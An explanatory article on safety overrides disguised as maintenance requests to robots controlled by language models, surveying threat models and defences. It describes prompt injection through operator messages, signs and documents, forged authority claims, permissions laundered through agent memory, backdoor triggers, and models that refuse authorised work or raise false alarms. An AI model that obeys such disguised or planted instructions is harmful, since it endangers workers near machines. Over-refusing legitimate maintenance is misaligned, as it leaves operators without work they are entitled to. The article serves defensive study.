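# Safety overrides disguised as maintenance instructions in robots controlled by language models

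## How robots take instructions in words and why maintenance suspends safeguards

A language-model robot controller uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn written or spoken instructions into plans or commands for a machine. A safety override disguised as maintenance is a request for such a controller to disable, suspend or bypass a safeguard, worded as routine servicing, calibration, testing or repair. The wording is plausible because real maintenance sometimes involves suspending safeguards. Technicians work inside guards that normally keep people out, and some tasks require the machine to move while they are there.

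Older robots were less vulnerable to disguised overrides. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes how engineers steered them by remote control or along fixed paths, or gave them a library of skills with text labels. A language model can turn a sentence that no programmer anticipated into an action. In SayCan, an early example, the model suggests a suitable action and the system selects the best match from a list of skills the robot has already learned. In other systems, the model writes program code for the robot. Operators can command these robots without a programming language, but nobody can list in advance all the sentences that will make them act.

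### From a sentence to a motor

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats, divides the path of an instruction into three modules. A planning module breaks the goal into a sequence of actions, a translation module turns the sequence into function calls, scripts or motor commands, and an execution module (the motors and grippers) carries them out. Sensors then report the result to the planner, which can correct its next step. Factories usually have one more stage before the motor, the programmable logic controller (PLC). This industrial computer reads sensors, runs a fixed program in real time and switches outputs such as motors and valves.

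*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting a language model to a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire, so that operators could talk to the machine instead of working through menus on a touch screen. If an operator asks it to start the process at 20 per cent higher speed, a speech-recognition model turns the recording into text. The text goes to a small language model on a local server, together with standing instructions and a list of available functions. The model outputs two function calls. One raises the variable for application speed by 20 per cent, and the other writes the name of the coating job into a variable that holds the requested action. Ordinary program code executes both calls over OPC UA, a standard protocol for exchanging industrial data. The machine's programmable logic controller (PLC) matches the name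 to one of its stored sequences and sends the job number to the robot's own controller, which drives the arm. Meanwhile, the same language model is queried again and composes a spoken confirmation.

The model only writes values into variables, and conventional machinery controls the motors. This rules out some faults, since the PLC runs only sequences it already holds, but speed is among the values the model writes. The model can read a stored minimum and maximum for each process parameter, but Hofmann and colleagues describe no step that enforces these limits. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, a study of safety decisions about commands to industrial controllers, observe that the design has no safety check between the model and the controller. Hofmann and colleagues say that safety levels or human approvals could be added. They do not say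 whether the PLC program or the protective hardware would refuse a dangerous value. Their general design also places the machine's credentials in the model's standing instructions, so the PLC receives the same client connection whoever is speaking to the model.

Their bench test, on a separate Siemens PLC with four parameters, suggests what errors can get through by accident when nothing checks the commands. They sent 50 commands to each of five language models and counted a command as correct only if every value was right. The models scored between 45 and 49. Most of the failures were sign errors. GPT-5, for example, raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In another case, a model executed the same adjustment twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 mini once asked the operator to confirm its interpretation, and the scoring counted that as a failure too. That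 rule is sensible when testing convenience, but it is a poor one for a machine that can hurt somebody. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a wrong speed would reach the PLC in the same form whether it came from a dropped minus sign or a deceptive request.

A designer could put checks at several points along this path. A filter could screen the operator's sentence before it reaches the planner, or the planner could refuse. Once the sentence has been translated into a named variable and a number, a program outside the language model could compare the proposed change with fixed rules. Taukoor and colleagues give this order: translate the command, read the machine's condition from a trusted source, check all the applicable rules, then allow or deny. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for such robots, has two gates between the planner and the low-level controller. One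 tests whether the action belongs to a mission that an authorised person signed, the other tests whether it is physically safe, and an action must pass both. Finally, the PLC and the protective hardware can block any command that reaches them.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots that use language models, lists the lack of a middle check as a separate weakness. When this check is missing, software dispatches a plan without comparing its speeds, waypoints and other parameters with safe and authorised limits. Much of the disagreement over disguised overrides is about which of these checks to rely on most.

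### What the safeguards are

A safety constraint is a limit that a machine must stay within to avoid harm, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm while a person is within reach.

An interlock is a mechanism or rule that prevents an action while a dangerous condition holds. One example from Taukoor and colleagues is a light curtain, a protective sensor that sends light beams across an opening. While something interrupts the beams, the machine's speed must be zero.

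A safety function, such as the emergency stop, is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The coating length on the spray-coating machine is presumably not a safety function, since a wrong value would ordinarily spoil a cable without injuring anyone. An interlock can also perform a safety function. For example, if a light curtain used as an interlock failed, people would be exposed to a moving machine.

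Machine state is the current condition of the equipment and its surroundings, such as speed, gate position, temperature or the level in a tank. Whether an order is safe often depends on it. In one test case that Taukoor and colleagues built, the rules allow a command to open a mixing tank's inlet valve when the tank is at 50 per cent but forbid it at 96 per cent. Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot moving forward, which is harmless in open space but may be catastrophic next to a person.

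### What maintenance involves

In normal production a traditional industrial robot runs in a cage or cell and people stay outside it. Maintenance puts people inside.

The safest arrangement is to cut the robot's power before working on it. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, a study from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Layne (2023) recommends complete power shutdown and lockout/tagout for non-routine work. Under lockout/tagout, a worker disconnects the machine from its energy sources, locks the disconnecting switch and attaches a warning tag so that nobody restores the power by mistake. Switching off the electricity may not be enough, because capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can also hold hazardous energy, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational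 Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) technical manual for inspectors.

Other tasks, such as teaching a robot a new path or testing a repaired joint, need the power on. OSHA describes a manual mode in which a trained worker leads the robot through its task with a teach pendant, a portable control device, and may stand inside the robot's restricted space. According to an older version of the OSHA manual, robots move slowly during these sessions. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) describes a case in Korea in which a crew reinstalls a robot that flips glass panels. Physical barriers surround the robot, but the worker tests its movement from inside them, guiding it by hand and in very small motions. The risk assessment for that job listed 33 hazards, 22 of them mechanical.

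Requests to suspend a safeguard are a routine part of maintenance. Some work can't be done while an interlock stops the arm whenever the gate is open, so sites suspend the interlock during that work. They follow a written procedure and use other protection in its place, such as reduced speed, key switches and hand-held enabling devices. Safeguards also need servicing. Sensors wear out and malfunction, and a technician who tests or replaces a light curtain's sensor takes the curtain out of service during the job.

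Security engineers regard maintenance periods as vulnerable to attack, whether or not the robot uses a language model. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists as a threat an intruder who uses a maintenance window to alter a controller's firmware, thereby changing its safety limits or protective functions.

### Injuries during maintenance, set-up and testing

The best American data concern deaths. Layne searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, investigation reports and other records, and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. In 24 of them, or 58.5 per cent, the written description mentioned maintenance of the robot. Seventeen of those descriptions named the task, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks are brief, so a full shutdown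 may seem more trouble than the job itself.

Layne treats the share of cases involving maintenance as a lower bound, because a short description can leave the maintenance out. Maintenance appears in 8 of 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 after that, though fuller records may explain much of the rise. The total of 41 cases is probably low as well, since it comes from a keyword search.

In three individual cases, the machine still had power. In the first robot death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting robot's cell without shutting down or locking out the power and was struck by the arm. Another worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for maintenance tools when the injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. A third was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

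The clearest breakdown of non-fatal injuries comes from Korea, where Lee and colleagues collected 369 accidents in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent happened during maintenance, 11 per cent during installation or preparation, and 46 per cent during operation. Lee and colleagues also associate the accidents during operation with abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Layne counts unjamming as maintenance, so the Korean maintenance share would probably be higher under Layne's definition.

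The largest American set of robot injury claims does not show how many injuries happened during maintenance. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims and sorted them by type of robot, whether it was caged and whether it had power, but not by whether anyone was servicing it. The robot was on in 522 cases and off in 202, and in 352 the reviewers could not tell. Industrial machinery mechanics filed 56 of the claims, but that is a poor proxy for maintenance injuries, since other workers clear jams too. One claimant had reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch when the wheel moved and ran over his hand. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, calls for more structured and detailed accident descriptions,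 and the gaps in the Ohio data support that recommendation.

Practitioners tend to state the point more strongly than the figures justify. Patrick Davison, who directed standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body, is quoted in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* as saying that serious injuries during production are "very unlikely" and that accidents usually happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting. The Korean figures support this only if the abnormal jobs in the operation category are not counted as production. The older OSHA text is more cautious, citing Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, repair, testing, set-up or adjustment.

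None of these sources gives the hours people spent on each kind of work, so the risk per hour cannot be calculated from them. Robots presumably spend far more time in production than under repair, so an hour of maintenance is probably more dangerous than the shares alone suggest. Language-model controllers barely existed in the years these studies cover, so the data cannot show how often such a controller would contribute to an injury. However, the studies do show that people are within reach of the robot during maintenance, the work that a disguised request imitates.

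### The same words for both

A technician who needs to calibrate a gate sensor might ask a language-model robot controller to suspend the gate interlock. Someone who wants the arm to run while a colleague is in the cell could send the same sentence, and so could an operator who means no harm but doesn't want to wait for the machine to stop.

These requests differ in who is asking, whether anyone approved the job, whether the power is off or the speed limited, and who is standing inside the guard. The sentence contains none of these facts. A longer sentence helps little, because a sender can falsely write that the cell is empty or that a supervisor has agreed. Taukoor and colleagues put claims of approval in a separate class because the text can show that the sender made the claim but not that it is true. A clumsy disguise may still be detectable, for instance if it names a safeguard unrelated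 to the stated job, but a careful one can use exactly the same words as a genuine request.

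## What a maintenance disguise does to a safety decision

A disguised request can contain one or more of three elements. In a bypass request, the sender asks the controller to disable, suspend or evade a safeguard. In an authority claim, the sender states without proof that they are entitled to ask or that somebody has approved the job. The third element is an ordinary-looking command that mentions neither safeguards nor permission and is dangerous only in the machine's present state. Maintenance framing can accompany any of these and misleads a planner in different ways, because a planner that has only the words must infer the sender's purpose and permission from them.

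### An arm with its gate open

Suppose a robot arm works in a fenced cell with one gate. Its speed limit is 1,500 mm/s when the gate is closed and 250 mm/s when it is open, because somebody may be inside. The lower limit is conventional for work beside a moving robot, and OSHA (1987) cites it as the American standard's recommended maximum for programming sessions. The controller then receives a message calling for 1,000 mm/s "for calibration".

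The command is acceptable if the gate is closed and the cell's other safety conditions hold, since the arm moves faster than the commanded speed in normal production. If the gate is open, the commanded speed is four times the permitted speed.

Raising the arm's speed from 250 to 1,000 mm/s multiplies its kinetic energy (½mv²) by (1,000/250)² = 16. If the moving parts had a mass of 20 kg, the energy would rise from about 0.6 joules to 10. Stopping distance also grows sixteenfold if the brakes slow the arm at the same rate. In the half second before anyone reacts, the arm travels 500 mm instead of 125. Even a slow arm can crush a hand against a fixture, so energy alone does not determine the injury, but a person near a fast arm has much less time to get out of the way.

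Calling the job "calibration" does not change any of these quantities. An honest technician running a real calibration would expose a colleague in the cell to the same danger from the arm. The job's purpose may matter when a supervisor decides whether to approve it, but the planner cannot use it to judge whether this movement is safe now.

### How each ingredient misleads a planner

The bypass request is the easiest to spot because the sender has to refer to the safeguard. But maintenance framing gives an innocent reason for the request, and a model trained on service manuals has presumably learned that such requests are normal. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) lists rewording harmful requests to sound ordinary as a known attack on robots. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that robots that refused blunt harmful commands accepted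 reframed ones.

A bypass also lasts longer than a one-time increase in speed, which makes only one movement dangerous. If the planner suspends the gate interlock, every later command runs without that protection until somebody restores it, including commands from people who don't know the interlock is off.

An ordinary-looking command contains nothing that the planner could flag as suspicious. The speed in the calibration message is one that the arm reaches every day. Taukoor and colleagues give a short proof that a filter cannot always judge such a command correctly from its text, however carefully it reads it. Let σ(c, s) be the correct decision, allow or deny, for command c in machine state s. They call safety "text-identifiable" if, for every command, σ(c, s) is the same in all states, so that the words alone determine the answer. The calibration command does not meet this condition,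 because the correct decision is "allow" with the gate closed and "deny" with it open. A filter that receives only the words gets the same input in both cases, so it returns the same answer and is wrong in one of them. If the filter instead guesses, allowing the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the gate is closed and 1 − q when it is open. These add up to 1, so on average it still gets only one of the two cases right.

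The proof applies only while the gate's position is missing from the input. A planner that receives the speed rule and a trusted reading from the gate switch has enough information to decide correctly, though it may still make a mistake. A text-only filter can also avoid the dangerous error by refusing every fast movement, which would stop production, or by deferring the decision to something that reads the switch. For some commands, the rules alone are enough to justify a refusal. If they never permit speeds above 1,500 mm/s, a request for 5,000 mm/s is wrong whether the gate is open or closed.

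When a message claims authority, its text does not show whether the approval was actually given. Suppose a supervisor approved the calibration on Monday but not on Tuesday, and the technician sends the same message on both days. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-based safeguards for AI agents, proves that identical transcripts can require opposite decisions if the text omits a fact that changes what is authorised. A planner that treats a confident tone, correct technical terms or a job title as evidence of approval is relying on things any sender can write.

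In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that language models judge who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when a label gives a different source. Models differ in how they act on a false claim. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested three coding agents with forged permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes acted on the forgery and Claude Fable 5.1 never did, though the samples were small and no robots were involved.

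Even a true claim that a task is maintenance may do little to show that it is safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an instruction to run an experiment does not define the maintenance window in which it may happen. Similarly, a supervisor who has approved "the calibration" may have meant a slow test with the gate open or a fast one with it closed. A valid approval also does not change the speed rule. Someone with the authority to order a calibration can still order it when the arm would hit a colleague.

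The maintenance job gives a reason to turn the interlock off, and the claimed approval makes the job look official. These details all come from one sender, so they don't corroborate each other, but a planner may treat them as separate pieces of evidence that agree.

### From the operator's message to the movement

In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha trace how a bad instruction could travel through a robot system. The system they model has a ground robot, an edge server (a nearby computer that collects sensor data and prepares the robot's tasks) and a language model that an outside company runs in the cloud. They draw it as a data-flow diagram, which shows each process, data store and outside party and the data that moves between them. They mark two trust boundaries, lines where security assumptions change, one around the edge server and one around the robot.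 Users, the cloud model, an external camera, outside information services and the physical surroundings are outside both.

The analysis concentrates on six crossings:

| Crossing | What passes | Part in a disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Instructions in, status reports out | A dishonest user sends the request |
| Edge server and cloud model | Assembled prompt out, plan back | The model returns an unsafe plan |
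| External camera to edge server | Video | A planted sign comes into view |
| Outside services and the edge server or cloud model | Documents, maps and other data | Planted text arrives in a document |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, sensor data back | The unsafe command reaches the robot |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | The arm moves, or its own camera sees a sign |

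At each crossing, Nagaraja and colleagues apply STRIDE, a standard checklist of six types of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiating an action (denying it afterwards), disclosing information, denying service and elevating privileges. They class prompt injection as tampering. That label is a little awkward when the operator is dishonest, because the operator's message arrives unaltered.

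They then trace chains of attack across several crossings. The shortest runs from the user to the edge server, on to the cloud model, back through the server to the robot, and into the physical surroundings. If the calibration message took this route, it would pass the user interface's check that it is well formed. A program called the prompt builder would then combine it with notes from the session, the site's safety policy and a description of the scene. The cloud model would return a plan that includes a speed of 1,000 mm/s. An orchestrator, the program that turns plans into commands, would match the steps to the robot's skills and send them over the wireless link, and the robot would carry them out.

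No component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The interface and the orchestrator check the plan's format, and 1,000 passes because it is a valid number. The scene description might include the open gate, and the policy might include the 250 mm/s limit. But both are text in the same prompt as the message, and only the language model, which the message is meant to mislead, takes them into account.

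The attack succeeds only if the attacker gets the instruction into the system, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and the checks before dispatch miss it. A defender can stop the attack by reliably preventing any one of these steps.

Nagaraja and colleagues based the threat model on an analysis of a design and did not test it on a physical robot. They support the chain with published attacks on other robots, but they can't say how many working systems lack an independent check. They also treat the robot as a single process and do not examine whether its controller would block a dangerous speed. In the guard-gate example, a controller wired directly to the gate switch could hold the arm at 250 mm/s even if the plan set a higher speed. The chain is therefore best read as a warning about designs that lack such a limit.

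### Instructions the operator did not write

A dishonest user, who may be a technician with genuine maintenance access, sends the request through the channel meant for instructions, using their own account or a stolen one. In prompt injection, the attacker instead places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a sign, a document or a stored note. Nagaraja and colleagues use the term more broadly, calling a hostile message from the user direct prompt injection and planted instructions indirect prompt injection.

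Different defences help depending on whether the false maintenance instruction comes from a dishonest operator or is planted where the robot will read it, such as on a sign. Checking a user's identity at least links a dishonest request to an account. When the instruction is planted, the user may be honest, properly logged in and asking for something harmless. A robot that ignores every sign is still exposed to a dishonest operator. After an accident, investigators might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because no component in the modelled system keeps tamper-evident logs. They could not reliably trace a movement to an operator's instruction, a generated plan, a sensor input or an alteration on the network.

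In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why planted instructions work. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, someone enters a command where the program expects data. Engineers can prevent it with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the example, the author of a planted note has no access to the arm's speed setting, but the planner does.

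Signs are difficult because a robot has to obey some of them. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, use the term "trust boundary confusion" for a robot's inability to tell real safety signs from misleading ones. They point out that a sign to turn right could guide a vehicle around a roadblock or over a cliff. In tests of seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the agents either ignored useful signs or followed harmful ones. A robot should respect a notice that a cell is closed for servicing, but ignore one that says the speed limit has been lifted. A designer could let signs add restrictions but never remove them. That rule would deal with these two notices, but not with the sign to turn right, and a false closure notice could still stop production.

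Documents can be harder for the site to monitor. In another of Nagaraja and colleagues' chains, the cloud model consults an outside service while preparing a plan, and the service returns a document with planted instructions. The exchange takes place on the model provider's systems and the site receives only the finished plan, so the edge server can't check the document and has no record that the model read it.

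A single deception can affect later tasks if the planted text enters session memory, because the prompt builder may retrieve it without any further action by the attacker. A model's own judgement can also become a false record. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that accepted a user's claimed identity but did not loosen their permissions. Even so, if a developer's software saves that judgement in memory as a verified role, a later step may treat the role as established.

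False permissions can appear in a model's memory without an attack. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had language models keep notes on who was allowed to do what, then gave only those notes to a second model that carried out requests. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later listed the supplier under refreshments too. That record had no authority to change the permission, but the note-keeping model added refreshments to the permission in its notes, so a later order for refreshments looked valid. Once such an error was in the notes, the second model acted on it in 99 per cent of trials.

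Those were procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks, but a robot's notes could fail in the same way. Suppose a supervisor lets a crew suspend the gate interlock for one afternoon, with other protection in place, and then withdraws the permission. If the planner's notes include the permission but not the withdrawal, the next request to suspend the interlock will look approved, even if the technician who sends it is honest.

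## The view that language models should recognise the disguise

A disguised request works by misleading a language model, so one answer is to make the model better at noticing the deception, or to add a second model that checks its work. One argument for this approach is that fixed rules are hard to write and can't cover every case. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe common-sense constraints that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate". For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, add that defences based on formal logic need carefully defined rules and expert knowledge, and that the rules usually carry over poorly to new settings.

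A language model can also use context that no rule mentions. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure but wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Similarly, a request to suspend a gate interlock makes sense while a technician replaces the gate sensor. It makes less sense during a production run with no repair booked, and a model that has the schedule could detect the mismatch without a rule about schedules.

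Before making a plan, the model can respond to an odd request with questions, such as which sensor is faulty or why the test needs full speed. An honest operator who chose a bad speed can then correct it, whereas a hard limit would only stop the arm. A dishonest sender can answer with another lie, so questions help mainly when the model can check the answers.

Recent models are quite good at recognising unauthorised tasks that look routine. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of software agents, GPT-5.5 scored 99.5 per cent for safety on such tasks. However, it completed only 28.7 per cent of authorised tasks that looked risky, and maintenance on a live robot often looks risky.

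### Google DeepMind's position

Google DeepMind has put much of its robot safety research into this kind of judgement. Its Gemini Robotics systems pair an embodied reasoning model, which interprets the scene, talks to people and plans the task, with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into motor control. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the first technical report on these systems, Google DeepMind trained the reasoning models on examples from ASIMOV, a collection of safety questions that Sermanet and colleagues generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. In one example, a recycling robot near a curious child receives an instruction to ignore the child and crush the rubbish, and the model has to answer whether the instruction is undesirable.

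A harder version, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025), tested leading models on 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the heaviest load the robot can lift. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The top models were weaker at judging actions, scoring 74 per cent on how an action would change the risk and 66 per cent on how severe an injury could still follow. A planner that receives a maintenance request also has to judge what an action will do.

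The models did worse again when they had to combine a stated limit with an image. Asked to point only at objects the robot could safely handle, they broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Those models are now a year old. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report "significant gains" for Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model in following safety instructions and detecting people. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came near and let it resume only once the area was clear.

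*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announces a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts correctly whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The view depends on these abilities. But neither announcement describes a test in which the sender lies about a job's purpose, and a model that recognises an honestly described hazard may still miss one hidden by such a lie.

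Google DeepMind proposes using other safeguards alongside the model. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese and states that "No single slice is a perfect barrier". The same page describes how the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models stop when a person enters their operating area, but says this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists new jailbreaking techniques, which are ways of getting round a model's safety training, as a misuse risk. It recommends connecting the action model both to a reasoning model and to hardware-specific, low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force.

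Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its newest reasoning model, goes further in its terms of use, which tell users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. That presumably includes a fenced cell whose gate interlock protects a technician. Someone who favours model judgement can accept all these conditions and still argue that the model should catch most disguised requests before they reach the lower layers.

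### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, developers adjust the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. A common method has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same request and mark the better one.
2. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

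If the people consistently prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous, the model learns to refuse similar requests. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model does much of the comparing, using a written list of principles.

Jindal and colleagues used a more specific method to teach a robot model to respect physical limits. They collected 200 pairs of an image and a constraint, and wrote out model reasoning for each. The reasoning lists every object in the image, marks whether each one satisfies the constraint, and points only at those that do. They first trained the model to reproduce both this reasoning and the answer, then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty whenever the model pointed at a forbidden object. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of those compared, its reasoning was half as long, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

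That is a large gain from 200 examples, and a similar exercise could help with maintenance requests. Developers could pair the same calibration message with an open gate in some examples and a closed gate in others, and reward a different answer in each case. The model would then learn to rely more on the gate's position and less on the word "calibration". This works only if the model's input includes the gate's position when the robot is in use.

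Refusals learned in conversation may also be less reliable in a robot. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a study of software agents, a model's own ability to refuse gets worse when it works as an agent, with descriptions of the tools it can call added to its input. A robot's planner normally works this way, since it needs a list of the functions that move the robot.

### Written rules in the model's instructions

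A site can add rules without retraining the model. Engineers write them in ordinary language, and software places them at the start of every prompt, so the model receives them along with the operator's request. Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a robot constitution. In their example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model is given the constitution, an image of the scene, the context and the instruction, and is asked whether the instruction breaks a rule. It answers yes, gives fire as the reason, suggests turning off the stove first and cites the rule about identifying hazards. An engineer can see from that answer which rule to amend, which is much harder with a refusal learned in training.

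Sermanet and colleagues also generated rules automatically. A model took a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator added it to the photograph, and the model wrote instructions for the new scene and rules to exclude the harmful ones. A further process amended the rules, which raised the model's agreement with human judgements under one constitution, or set of rules, from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Even the best constitution reached only 84.3 per cent.

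A written rule such as "Never suspend an interlock" would block genuine repairs, so somebody will add an exception for approved maintenance. The model then has to decide whether the exception applies, and a disguised request includes the claims that suggest it does. Describing acceptable jobs more carefully in the exception also makes it easier for a dishonest technician to know what to claim.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, put a "security prefix" before the main prompt each time a mobile robot consulted GPT-4o. They also added a check in ordinary program code. Before the robot moves, the code takes the measured distance to obstacles in each direction around the robot's heading, subtracts the length of the proposed move and rejects the move if too little space would remain. They report a 30.8 per cent improvement under injection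 attacks for the combined framework, so the gain can't be attributed to the prefix alone. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tested software agents, found that intervening when an agent executes an action worked substantially better than defences placed in the prompt.

### Filtering the request

A content filter checks the operator's message before it reaches the planner. The filter is usually a separate model that scores the text for harmfulness. Software compares the score with a threshold and either passes the message to the planner or blocks it. A filter can be small and fast, and engineers can replace it without changing the planner.

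Which harmful requests a language model catches depends on the harms its developers had in mind. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the policies that Gemini Robotics models inherit from Google's chat models cover hate speech, sexually explicit material and the disclosure of personal information. These policies matter for what a robot says to people, but a request to run an arm at 1,000 mm/s for calibration contains none of those things.

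A site could train its own filter on requests to suspend safeguards, but genuine technicians write such requests too. Lowering the threshold for blocking a request would catch more disguised overrides but also block more legitimate maintenance. A filter that screens only the operator's messages would also miss instructions planted in a sign or a document.

### A second model that reviews the plan

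The remaining mechanism waits until the planner has produced something concrete, and then asks another language model whether it is safe. PROTEA, which Altaweel and colleagues designed, is a detailed example. The reviewing model works through the plan one action at a time:

1. PROTEA removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from the description of the robot's surroundings.
2. The reviewer receives the next action, the list of valid actions, the current state of the surroundings and the actions so far. It returns a verdict of malicious or not malicious.
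3. If the action is malicious, execution stops. If not, a second call to a language model predicts how the action will change the surroundings, and PROTEA stores the result for the next step.

The stored state helps when each action is harmless by itself. In Popular Science's example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medication in it a few steps earlier.

Altaweel and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, in which the reviewer reads the whole plan and the full description of the surroundings at once. To test both, they built a dataset called HarmPlan from 750 harmless plans in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and 91 harmful behaviours they wrote by hand. Fifty of the behaviours were direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 unfolded over 6 to 13 actions, such as pouring detergent into a glass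 and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

They then inserted the behaviours into the harmless plans at three levels of difficulty. In easy plans, the harmful actions sit together at the beginning or end. In medium plans, two to four harmless steps separate them, and in hard plans, five or more do. Finally, they ran the plans in the simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

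Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the reviewer caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. For three models the figures were:

| Reviewing model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
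| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

When these models reviewed each step separately, they raised many more false alarms and caught almost no extra harm. Nearly a third of Grok-3-mini's alarms were false. The models treated walking towards a bin as a sign that something valuable was about to go into it, and marked wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as malicious.

Three other models had the opposite problem and missed many harmful plans. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. They missed most when the harmful steps were far apart, and they caught substantially more when they reviewed the plan step by step. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. All six models are old or small by current standards, and a newer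 model would probably do better with either method.

The precision figures also overstate how well the reviewer would perform in practice, because harmful plans are far more common in HarmPlan than they would be at work. If half the plans in the dataset were harmful, Grok-3-mini's whole-plan figures would mean that it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the harmless ones. At a site where one plan in a thousand was harmful, that rate would produce about 73 false alarms for each real one.

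HarmPlan's more basic limitation as evidence about maintenance is that its harmful steps have nothing to do with the task. A careful reader can see that a step such as putting detergent into a coffee maker doesn't belong. In a disguised maintenance request, the dangerous step is the task itself, so a plan to suspend the interlock, move the arm and restore the interlock looks the same whether the repair is real or invented. None of HarmPlan's six categories of harm, which include fire, poisoning and damage to property, involves disabling a safeguard.

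### Comparing the command with the request

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) use a second model for a narrower task, checking whether the first model's command matches the user's instruction in meaning. If it does, the command goes to the robot. If not, the system blocks it and issues a warning. The check is a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through poisoned training data and later triggers with a particular phrase. In their tests, the trigger phrase made a compromised model turn the robot left when the user had asked for something else.

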